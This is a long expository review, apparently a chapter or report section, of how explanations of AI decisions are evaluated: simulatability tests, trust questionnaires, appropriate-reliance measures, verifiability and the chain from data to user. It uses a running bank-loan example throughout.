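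In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) translated the scale and asked 15 experts which items were necessary. The Italian version leaves out the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, because only about half of the experts considered it necessary. Five students then checked the wording. Attanasio and Mortezapour advise caution because they did not test whether people's answers stay stable over time. Another problem is that a loan officer could sincerely agree with the statement that the data included all the relevant causal factors and still be wrong.

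The most widely used trust questionnaire measures trust in the system rather than in its explanations. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automation in general. People rate its twelve items from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, so they treated them as two ends of one scale.

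In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that either worked well or failed, then gave them a questionnaire. The bad chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The answers easily distinguished good systems from bad ones, with average trust of 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. But a single score fitted the answers poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better.

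Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. A bank officer might trust an AI with salaried applicants and distrust it with self-employed ones, and a single score would make her look indifferent. The researchers acknowledge that the split between trust and distrust could instead come from the negative wording of the distrust items. The questionnaire also doesn't measure reliance.

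A newer scale measures whether people understand the inputs an AI system uses, which they must do before they can understand an explanation based on them. If a bank tells an applicant that his "character" score was too low, he won't understand this, however clearly it is written, unless he knows what the score measures. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) had 1,440 people rate inputs such as debt and credit score on statements like "I know what this feature measures". They used half the participants' ratings to group related statements and the other half's to confirm the grouping. This is much stronger validation than the satisfaction or causability scale received.

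The scale also includes a question about whether it is fair for the input to influence the outcome. This is an odd measure of understanding, because an officer who knows exactly what a postcode is but objects to its use would give it a lower score.

In a follow-up, *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the ratings to choose a model's inputs. They took the ten most useful inputs, kept the five that people rated most understandable, and found that the models still performed well. The idea is appealing because it makes a faithful explanation easier to read without changing what the explanation reports. They have not yet tested whether users understand the new explanations better.

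### Asking people to predict the AI

All these questionnaires record what people say about their own understanding or trust, even when their reliability is high. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which compared highlighted words with written explanations, the ratings of understandability had an alpha of 0.88. This shows that people answered similar questions similarly, which they could do while completely misunderstanding the system.

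Simulatability tests use questions that have right answers. In the forward version, the officer predicts the AI's recommendation from the application and the explanation. One weakness is that the explanation may give the answer away. "Recent missed payments suggest strain on his finances" makes a refusal easy to guess, so she could answer correctly without learning anything about the AI.

The counterfactual version avoids this by changing the case. The officer sees the original application, the recommendation and the explanation. She then predicts what the AI would recommend if, for example, the same man had missed no payments.

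Chen and colleagues give an example of an explanation that was sensible and factually correct but still misled the reader about the model. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find.

They score explanations in two ways, using only the follow-up questions for which the explanation supports a prediction:

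precision = share of those questions on which people's predictions match the model's answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

An explanation that helps only with questions about pork in Morocco would have low generality, even if every prediction were right. On yes-or-no factual questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent. Chen and colleagues consider this low because guessing would get about half right. The method matters more than the figure because those models are now old.

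This design doesn't show whether people would have predicted just as well without the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) address this by asking for every prediction twice. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (really GPT-4), and a changed question, such as "Do some birds fly?" in place of "Do all birds fly?" They predicted the robot's answer to the changed question, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They then did the same while seeing the robot's explanation. Hong and Roth used 50 questions, with seven changed versions of each, and told participants to predict the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

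Hong and Roth found that explanations improved people's predictions. They also ran a larger test with language models as the predictors. For a weaker model, reasoning traces raised accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and explanations written after the answer raised it by 31.5. For a stronger model, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points, largely because it could already predict many of the answers. The traces were more detailed but had no clear advantage over the explanations written after the answer.

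The size of the gain also depended on how the experimenters changed the questions. When they added background facts, the stronger model answered 62.7 per cent of them correctly without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. A researcher could therefore make the same explanation look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

That choice matters at the bank too. Suppose most low earners live in the postcodes the AI penalises. An officer who believes the letter about income will predict most refusals correctly, but for the wrong reason. The test will reveal her mistake only if it includes applicants who have the same income but different postcodes.

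Predicting an AI's output is harder when it writes text, such as a summary, because people can't guess the exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) argues that an explanation can still help by narrowing the possibilities. For example, if the explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect the model's summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony.

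### Feeling that you understand

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. A driver who uses cruise control every day may feel sure she understands it, then realise she has no idea how it detects the car's speed. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after a 2002 paper by Rozenblit and Keil. Hoffman and colleagues cite this and related research, and say that asking people to explain what they understand can correct the illusion.

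Something similar seems to happen with AI. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, describe a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users' ratings of their own understanding fell after they took a test on how the system worked. Researchers who had collected only the first ratings would have overestimated how well the explanations worked. Because the test changes the ratings, it makes sense to collect them before and after.

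Different tests of understanding can also give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well but understood it poorly. They recommend using more than one method. For example, researchers could ask people to find mistakes planted in an explanation, or to predict an output, explain their prediction and rate their confidence in it. The confidence rating is especially useful because researchers can use it to identify people who are sure of a wrong prediction.

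Another weakness of ratings is that good writing can raise them. The letter about income and missed payments is clear and seems complete, so it would probably score well on the satisfaction scale. Even a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about why the AI produced its output, might get a decent score. Chen and colleagues found that explanations people considered more plausible did not reliably help them predict the model's behavior better. They warn that training models to win human approval may therefore not make their explanations more informative.

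This objection is strong against ratings but mostly doesn't apply to comprehension tests. The correct answer on such a test is what the AI actually does, so a fluent explanation that misleads people gets a low score. Chen and colleagues tested this by making a model justify answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

But these tests measure whether people know what the AI will do, not whether they know when it is wrong. An officer could predict every recommendation the AI makes and still not know which applicants would repay. According to Shymanski et al., Buçinca and colleagues found that neither people's ratings nor their scores on tests of understanding were good predictors of how well explanations help people and AI work together.

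## The view that a good explanation improves reliance on the AI

People who hold this view judge an explanation by whether it helps the user follow the AI when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. If a loan officer understands every explanation but approves the same bad loans as before, the bank has gained very little.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that earlier research mostly tried to increase people's acceptance of AI advice. That goal suits a financial adviser who earns commission on what clients buy, but a bank officer who accepts every AI recommendation can never do better than the AI. Researchers want "complementary performance", where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To achieve this, the officer has to catch some of the AI's mistakes.

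### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by observing people's decisions. They found three definitions in use.

Ten of the studies used the "traditional view", which compares the officer's final decision with the advice, regardless of what she thought beforehand. She therefore gets credit for following a correct recommendation to refuse even if she had already decided to refuse.

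Another ten used the "appropriateness" view from Schemmer and colleagues, in which the officer decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. Researchers count only the cases where her first decision differed from the advice, since otherwise they can't tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer and advice that merely agrees with a wrong answer they already had.

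The other two studies used Cabitza and colleagues' "dominance" view. It concerns whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful, and includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Its labels can be confusing. For example, an officer who gives up her wrong answer for the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", although her reliance is appropriate under the other two views.

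### One hundred loan files

Suppose the bank gives our officer 100 old loan files with known outcomes and asks her whether each borrower repaid. The AI is right about 70 files and wrong about 30. Before she sees its advice, the officer is wrong about 20 of the 70 and right about 18 of the 30. On her own she would get 68 right, and the AI would get 70.

She and the AI agree from the start on 62 files, and they are both wrong about 12 of those. If she keeps her answer whenever they agree, the advice can affect only the other 38.

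Without explanations, a user switches to the AI's right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where her first answer was wrong, and rejects the AI's wrong answer in 12 of the 18 cases where her first answer was right. With explanations, she switches in 16 of the 20 but rejects the wrong answer in only 6 of the 18.

| Measure | What it counts | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the advice, out of 100 | 80% | 90% |
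| Switching | Disagreements where she adopts the AI's answer, out of 38 | 47% | 74% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice she ends up following, out of 30 | 60% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice she ends up rejecting, out of 70 | 11% | 6% |
| Relative AI reliance | Right advice she switches to after starting wrong, out of 20 | 60% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | Wrong advice she resists after starting right, out of 18 | 67% | 33% |
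| Accuracy | Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 74% | 72% |

Her agreement with the AI rises from 80 to 90, while her correct decisions fall from 74 to 72. The explanations lead her to accept four more right answers from the AI but also to give up six right answers of her own. A researcher who measured only agreement or under-reliance would probably have called the explanations a success.

Schemmer and colleagues designed the two relative measures to show this kind of trade-off:

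relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong

The trade-off also occurs in real experiments. For instance, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature attributions but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

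Some of these terms have more than one meaning. In the table, over-reliance is a share of all wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that counts only the right answers a person abandoned, as a share of all initial disagreements. With that formula, the officer's over-reliance without explanations is 6 out of 38, or 16 per cent, instead of 60 per cent. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

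When the decision is a number, researchers can use the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first puts the risk of default at 20 per cent, the AI estimates 32, and she settles on 26, the weight is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Like agreement, the weight measures how much the advice influenced her but not whether she was right to follow it.

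Schemmer and colleagues also set a pass mark for appropriate reliance: the person and the AI together must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Our officer passes both with explanations (72) and without them (74), since both scores beat the AI's 70. A bank that looked only at the pass mark could introduce explanations that made its decisions worse.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definitions of reliance don't separate following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If an ideal officer could tell from the files which side was right in all 38 disagreements, she would follow the AI in 20 of them and get 88 decisions right overall.

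Without explanations, our officer follows the AI in 18 disagreements. By this definition she relies on it slightly too little, even though her over-reliance in the table is 60 per cent. If she had followed it in the best 18 cases, she would have got 86 decisions right. She gets 14 fewer right than the ideal, 2 because she follows the AI too rarely and 12 because she follows it in the wrong cases.

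With explanations, she follows the AI in 28 disagreements. Even if she chose the best 28 cases, she would get only 80 decisions right, so she loses 8 decisions by following the AI too often and another 8 by choosing the wrong cases. The loss from choosing the wrong cases has fallen from 12, but partly because following the AI this often leaves her fewer choices to get wrong.

Separating the two problems is useful because they may need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate the AI is could correct a mistaken general belief about it. If people have the right general belief but still rely on the AI in the wrong cases, they may need stronger incentives or a better display of the information.

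### Checking has to be possible

To raise both relative measures at once, an explanation may need to help people check whether the AI's answer is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they do this. The paper uses the example of an AI that says a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. In many computer science problems, too, finding a solution may take a very long time but checking one is quick.

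The same explanation format can let users check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If the AI says where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the user can verify the answer from that sentence. But if it says a film review is favourable and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still can't tell whether it is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

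Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer. In all five where they did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they did so after the results were published.

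They give two reasons why knowing the AI's reasoning often doesn't help. First, the AI can be wrong for a plausible reason. Missed payments are a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but some people who miss payments go on to repay. Second, the AI can be right for a bad reason. If the officer sees that it relied on postcode, she may reject its recommendation even though this man would have defaulted. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to assess him from scratch.

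Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether people can check the answer. An explanation that the AI made up afterwards would still be useful if it pointed the officer to something she could confirm. This only partly conflicts with the view that faithfulness comes first, because Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or learn over time what it is good at. For example, a chart with postcode at the top would be very useful to the bank's auditors, even if it didn't help the officer judge whether this man will repay.

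Loan recommendations are hard to check because repayment depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as redundancy or illness. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's errors are random, nobody can identify them, and the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have a pattern. The officer can still check some of the information behind the recommendation. She can confirm that debts take 36 per cent of the man's income, or discover that the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name.

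An explanation can also distract people from the evidence they need for checking. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. The correlation between reliance and use of explanations was weak (0.26) and doesn't show which came first. Still, the finding suggests that people inclined to check may want the source documents more than the AI's account of them.

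### Checking has to be worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI against the benefit of a right answer, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. For example, an officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock may not check an explanation even when she can. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone.

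The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that picked one of four possible exits from a maze. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall when the AI was wrong. They measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

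In the first study, people over-relied about equally with and without explanations on easy 10-by-10 mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted this because checking a path saves little effort when the maze is simple. On hard 50-by-50 mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, with an estimated difference of 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76). The researchers had also expected a reduction on medium 25-by-25 mazes but did not find a clear one.

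The next study replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which contain the same information but are tedious to follow. On both medium and hard mazes, people over-relied more with written directions than with highlighted paths, and the directions did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

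Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied the reward, offering each of 114 people a bonus of 1 cent per right answer on some hard mazes and 50 cents on others. Participants over-relied on the AI less when the bonus was higher, with or without explanations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't help deferring to a machine.

The last study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer for solving it with an explanation as well. The experimenters adjusted the lower reward until people were roughly indifferent between the two options. People gave up more credits when the explanation saved them more work, about 17 more on medium mazes than on easy ones and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

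These experiments give good evidence that effort matters, but the explanations were unusually helpful. Every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules, such as by going through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are not this perfect, and a bad loan recommendation rarely contains such an obvious error. The experiments also had low stakes and used a task that some participants enjoyed.

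Still, the effort account suggests changes that a bank could make without touching the AI. If the officer must write a memo for every override but not for an acceptance, the bank is making it easier to agree with the AI than to override it. The bank could shorten the memo, or link each reason to the page of the file where she can confirm it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of AI advisers, distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from those that make it look more authoritative or complete. A link to the payment record would make checking easier, while a longer, more polished rationale might well just make the answer look more authoritative.

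### When less trust gives better decisions

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that giving a good AI's advice its full weight can backfire when the officer and the AI rely on the same evidence. Suppose she has already marked the applicant down for his missed payments, and the AI then recommends refusal largely because of the same missed payments. If she treats this as an independent opinion, she counts the missed payments twice, a mistake economists call "correlation neglect".

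In the model, evidence is a number that is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. An officer who completely ignores the overlap decides by the sign of this total:

total = her evidence + trust × the AI's evidence

Trust of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight, and trust of 0.5 gives it half. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. Kong and colleagues prove that a weak enough AI will make this officer less accurate than she would be alone whenever

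overlap > 1 − trust ÷ 2

At full trust, the danger begins when the overlap exceeds 50 per cent. At half trust, it begins at 75 per cent.

With 90 per cent overlap and full trust, the AI's evidence must be at least 80 per cent as informative as the officer's for its advice to help. With half trust, 60 per cent is enough. An AI at 70 per cent would therefore worsen a fully trusting officer's judgement but improve a half-trusting officer's. Kong and colleagues call the harmful combinations the "impairment" region.

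With a strong AI, low trust becomes the problem. Suppose the overlap is 50 per cent and the AI's evidence is one and a half times as informative as the officer's. The two together are more accurate than the AI alone if she trusts it fully, but less accurate if she gives it half weight, which puts the bank in the "automation" region. The "complementarity" region, where the person and the AI together are the most accurate option, lies between impairment and automation. The trust level that maximises accuracy therefore depends on the AI, the person and how much evidence they share, so full trust is not always the right target.

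Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first on their own and then after seeing a response from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The AI's help raised accuracy from 61 to 82 per cent, but people gave its evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.1 per cent for people using it.

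Kong and colleagues then simulated better-calibrated trust. Whenever the person and the AI disagreed, they chose the answer more likely to be right given the person's confidence and the AI's record on that question. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. They think the real participants did better with Llama because participants could read its answers and judge the reasoning, which the simulation didn't take into account.

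ChatBench is good evidence that too little trust can be harmful when the AI is strong. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that low trust can protect people, because the estimated overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's was only 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama. The data also ruled out the assumption that people ignore overlap completely. A loan officer and an AI that read the same credit file may share far more evidence. An explanation that listed the facts behind a recommendation could help her notice the overlap, but the experiment did not test explanations.

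### Missing answers and misleading scores

All these measures only work if someone knows the right answer. The bank in our example can use old loans, whose outcomes it knows, but those leave out the people it refused.

Fok and Weld offer a partial solution. They imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives a loan officer the same advice, that the borrower is unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other doesn't. On the usual definition, the officer was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would call her reliance appropriate if she followed the AI when she could *expect* it to do better than she would. They call this "strategy-graded" reliance, and the usual definition "outcome-graded" reliance.

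Strategy grading reduces the need for known outcomes but doesn't remove it. The bank can use the AI's and the officer's records on similar loans to estimate what to expect, so it doesn't have to wait for the outcome of the current case. But those records still depend on known outcomes, and the bank has the fewest of these for the kinds of people it usually refuses.

It helps even less when there is no right answer to record. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that this may be true of personal and moral advice. Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about text from generative AI, which people can edit or use in part as well as accept or reject. The reliance measures in this section were built for narrower decisions, in which the advice is right or wrong and people either accept or reject it.

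Another objection is that reliance scores can improve even when people understand no more than before. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns that this does not show people telling right advice from wrong, because the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between the two. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow the AI will raise the overall score if the AI is right in most of the cases where it and the person disagree.

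This is a good reason to report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately instead of relying on a single score. Separate scores would expose the problem, as they do in the loan example. If both rise, the officer is getting better at telling good advice from bad. She may not be able to say how, but people who hold this view can accept that, since they care about her decisions. If the bank also needs her to explain a refusal to the applicant, it should test that separately.

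The relative measures leave out the 12 files where the officer and the AI were both wrong from the start, even though a good explanation might have helped her notice the shared mistake. These may also be the files where she is least likely to examine the AI's reasoning. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so an officer who has already decided to refuse may hardly read the AI's reasons for refusing.

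## The view that trust depends on the whole chain from data to user

Suppose the two missed payments on our applicant's file belong to another man with the same name. The officer's bar chart shows that missed payments add 8 percentage points to the applicant's risk. The chart is faithful, because they do add that much in the model. The officer also understands the chart and could predict what the AI would recommend for a similar file. But the refusal depends on a mistake by the credit bureau, the company that supplies the payment records, and nothing in the chart would lead her to suspect it.

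Cases like this persuade some researchers that nobody can judge an explanation on its own, because faults in every earlier step carry over into it. In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) drew a "dependency model", a diagram showing what an explanation depends on, from the training data to the user, and who is responsible for each part.

### From the data to the officer's screen

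The diagram distinguishes a model class, a general type of model such as a decision tree, from a model instance, a particular model trained on data. Likewise, SHAP is an explainer method, and the copy of SHAP that a bank has set up for its loan AI is an explainer instance.

Arrows run from each block to the blocks that depend on it. The model class and the training data lead to the model instance, which leads to the model output. The explainer instance, which produces the explanation, depends on the explainer method and, according to its type, on some or all of the training data, the model instance and the model output. The user may then see some or all of the explanation, the output and the data.

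Behind the data, the models and the explainers are the people or organisations that provide them. A single company might provide everything, or each part might come from someone different. At our bank, the chain could look like this:

| Block | Where it comes from | A fault that could enter there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The bank's branches and the credit bureau | Some branches record a late payment as missed sooner than others |
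| Model class | The researchers who invented this type of model | It can only add up separate factors, so it ignores combinations |
| Model instance | The vendor that trained it | The vendor had data on very few self-employed borrowers |
| Model output | The model instance | A cut-off turns a risk of 32 per cent into a flat "refuse" |
| Explainer method | Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP | People easily mistake its scores for causes |
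| Explainer instance | The bank's data team | The team compares the applicant with an unhelpful group |
| Explanation | The explainer instance | The screen has room for only three factors |
| User | The bank, which employs the officer | She is suspicious of anyone who changes jobs often |

Sperrle and colleagues use the diagram to describe how bias spreads. Bias can enter at any block, deliberately or by accident, and then moves forward along the arrows. For example, a data provider might discriminate against foreigners for political reasons, and that bias would carry into every later block.

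The first row of the table shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose one branch records a payment as missed after a day, and another waits thirty days. Two men, one at each branch, have both paid five days late twice. The first man's file shows two missed payments and the second man's shows none, so the model gives the first man a higher risk. His bar chart correctly attributes 8 points to missed payments. If a tester deleted them from his file, the risk would fall, so the explanation would also do well on a deletion test. The officer sees a sensible reason that is true of the model, and becomes more confident in a refusal that depends on which branch the man used.

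This is why Sperrle and colleagues warn that even faithful explanations can mislead people. Explanations of single cases may each be correct without any of them revealing that the model is poor. Explanations can also expose a bias, as a chart with postcode at the top would, but they don't remove it. Sperrle and colleagues recommend correcting a bias where it arises, so here the bank would need to change how the first branch records late payments.

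Someone who puts faithfulness first could accept all of this and reasonably reply that the explanation did what it was meant to do, which was to describe the model, and that the fault was in the data. The late payments show that a good explanation isn't enough to justify trust in a recommendation, not that the explanation was bad. But the officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, so the bank has to evaluate more than the explainer.

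The explainer can introduce a bias of its own, even when its arithmetic is right. SHAP measures how far an applicant's score is from an average, and someone has to choose which applicants to include in that average. Suppose the model penalises our applicant's postcode. If the bank's data team uses all applicants, the chart will have a bar for postcode. If the team uses only applicants from his own postcode, that bar will disappear, because they all have the same postcode. Both charts are accurate, but the second explains why he scored worse than his neighbours, and an officer who doesn't know this will conclude that postcode played no part.

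The user is the last place where bias can enter, because she brings her own experience and knowledge. Sperrle and colleagues write that biases added along the way increase the ones already there. This seems too strong, because biases can also offset each other. If the officer grew up in the postcode that the model penalises and tends to give people from there the benefit of the doubt, her bias may cancel some of the model's. The bank shouldn't count on this, but removing one bias from the chain could make the final decisions worse.

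### Trust builds in the other direction

Sperrle and colleagues argue that trust moves backward along the same chain. People usually begin with the outputs and explanations in front of them, rather than by trusting something abstract, such as a type of model. If the outputs and explanations seem right, people start to trust the model and the explainer that produced them, and eventually the organisations that provided both.

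In her first week with the AI, our officer might notice that its recommendations usually match her own and that its reasons look sensible. After a month she stops thinking about individual charts and regards the explainer as reliable. After a year she thinks well of the vendor, and when it sells the bank a fraud detector, she may trust the new product before seeing any of its output.

Her past experiences affect how quickly this happens. Sperrle and colleagues imagine a user who has had bad experiences with deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks, but good ones with a particular technology company. That user would approach the company's new deep learning product with two prejudices, one against it and one in its favor.

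Trust that grows this way has a weakness, because it starts from whether the outputs match the user's expectations. The bank's AI learned from loans that officers like ours handled. If those officers were unfairly suspicious of certain applicants, the AI may have learned to reproduce their bias, and its explanations will look right to her partly because she shares it. Bias carried forward from the data can therefore start trust moving back along the chain. She would have better grounds for trust if she ran the AI on customers she has known for twenty years. Sperrle and colleagues make a similar point about users who supply their own data, since they know it well enough to judge what the model does with it.

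The diagram presents this order of events as a hypothesis, and the evidence on how far trust spreads is mixed. Alarcon and Capiola, in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), cite a study in which the failure of one autonomous system lowered people's trust in that system but not in others like it. They also cite research in which a fault in one part of an aircraft or a robot swarm reduced trust in unrelated parts. It is hard to predict from these findings whether one absurd explanation would make the officer lose trust in the vendor or only ignore the explanation.

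### Trusting the explanation or trusting the model

Developers usually add explanations to increase trust, and measure success by how much users trust the system as a whole. Sperrle and colleagues argue that researchers should also measure trust in the explanation, because the two can differ. An officer might trust the AI because of its excellent record but think the bar charts it gives as explanations are nonsense.

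Trust in an explanation and trust in the model can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the chart puts postcode at the top and the officer believes it. She may then trust the model less because she trusts the chart, which is what the bank should want if the model is unfair. A questionnaire about the system alone would show a fall in trust, making the explanation look like a failure.

Sperrle and colleagues also object that an explainer doesn't settle users' doubts about a model if they can't see how the explainer works or verify its explanations. This is "explaining a black box with a black box", and it gives users a reason to doubt the explainer too. The officer who was unsure whether to believe the AI, for example, would also be unsure whether to believe the chart explaining its output.

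This charge is strongest against the written rationale, because the text generator that produces it is itself too complicated to understand. It is weaker against SHAP, because its method is public and a specialist can test it on a scorecard whose rules are known. The officer doesn't need to understand the explainer if someone she has good reason to trust has tested it, but this adds the tester to the chain of people she depends on.

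A user can check some explanations for herself, but confirming a fact about an applicant doesn't confirm how the model used it. Suppose the rationale for a refusal is that two missed payments raised the applicant's score. The payment record can show that he missed the payments, but not that they raised his score. Finding them in the record may well make her trust the rationale more, although the model could have refused him because of his postcode.

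### What else the officer trusts, and why

An explanation is only one influence on trust, and other theories of trust cover the rest more fully. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is about machines such as autopilots and was written well before today's explainers existed. It describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. It also describes paper mill operators who made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

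Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trusting a machine: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). The loan officer might think the AI is accurate, that it weighs sensible factors, or that the bank bought it to treat applicants fairly. Explanations mainly concern process, which may be partly why they often increase trust even when people shouldn't rely on the model. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) suggest that people in these studies may have come to think better of the system's process or its makers' intentions without thinking it any more capable.

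Lee and See also give more precise targets than simply increasing trust. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. If the AI's accuracy fell from 90 to 60 per cent and the officer trusted it only slightly less, her trust would have poor resolution. Specificity is whether she trusts the parts of the machine that deserve it more than the parts that don't. The dependency diagram shows where trust might spread, but it includes no equivalent measures of whether that trust is deserved.

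Lee and See's diagram is a loop. Information about the machine reaches the user through a display and shapes her beliefs. Those beliefs shape her trust, which affects whether she intends to rely on the machine, and relying on it gives her new information. Reputation, gossip, workplace structure and culture influence her at different points in the loop. Later researchers have made less use of this part of their work. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), they mostly cite Lee and See for distinctions such as calibration.

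### Explanations as cues

Liao and Sundar treat an explanation as a "trustworthiness cue", which is anything in a system that can contribute to a user's judgement of whether to trust it. Accuracy figures, certificates, colleagues' ratings and sleek design are also cues. People may examine a cue's content carefully, or they may apply a rule of thumb such as the "explainability heuristic", by which they take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is capable. An officer who uses this rule will see a bar chart as a sign of capability, whatever the bars show.

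The same explanation can therefore be a good cue for one person and a bad one for another. Liao and Sundar give the example of an imaginary app that diagnoses common diseases and shows which symptoms mattered most. A doctor can compare those symptoms with her own medical knowledge, but a patient without that knowledge may just be impressed. Liao and Sundar think doctors' ratings of the app or a certificate from a review board would serve him better. They base these judgements on earlier research rather than an experiment with the app, but the judgements suggest that a bank should choose different cues for officers and applicants.

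Dishonest developers can supply misleading cues, so Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favour expensive ones. They borrow the idea from evolutionary psychology, where a signal is reliable if a person or animal without the advertised quality couldn't produce it. They consider a user-friendly explanation a more expensive cue than an accuracy figure, and an audit more expensive still. However, an expensive cue can still mislead, because a vendor with a bad model can buy the same attractive charts at the same price as a vendor with a good one. A strict audit is more reliable because a bad model is less likely to pass it. Liao and Sundar also acknowledge that costly cues could put small companies at a disadvantage.

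Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe four things that have to go right before a cue can help. Suppose the vendor has tested how accurate the AI is for self-employed applicants, and our applicant is self-employed:

- The cue must be relevant. The test result is relevant because it concerns people like him, whereas the vendor's famous logo tells the officer very little.
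- It must be available, so the vendor has to publish the result.
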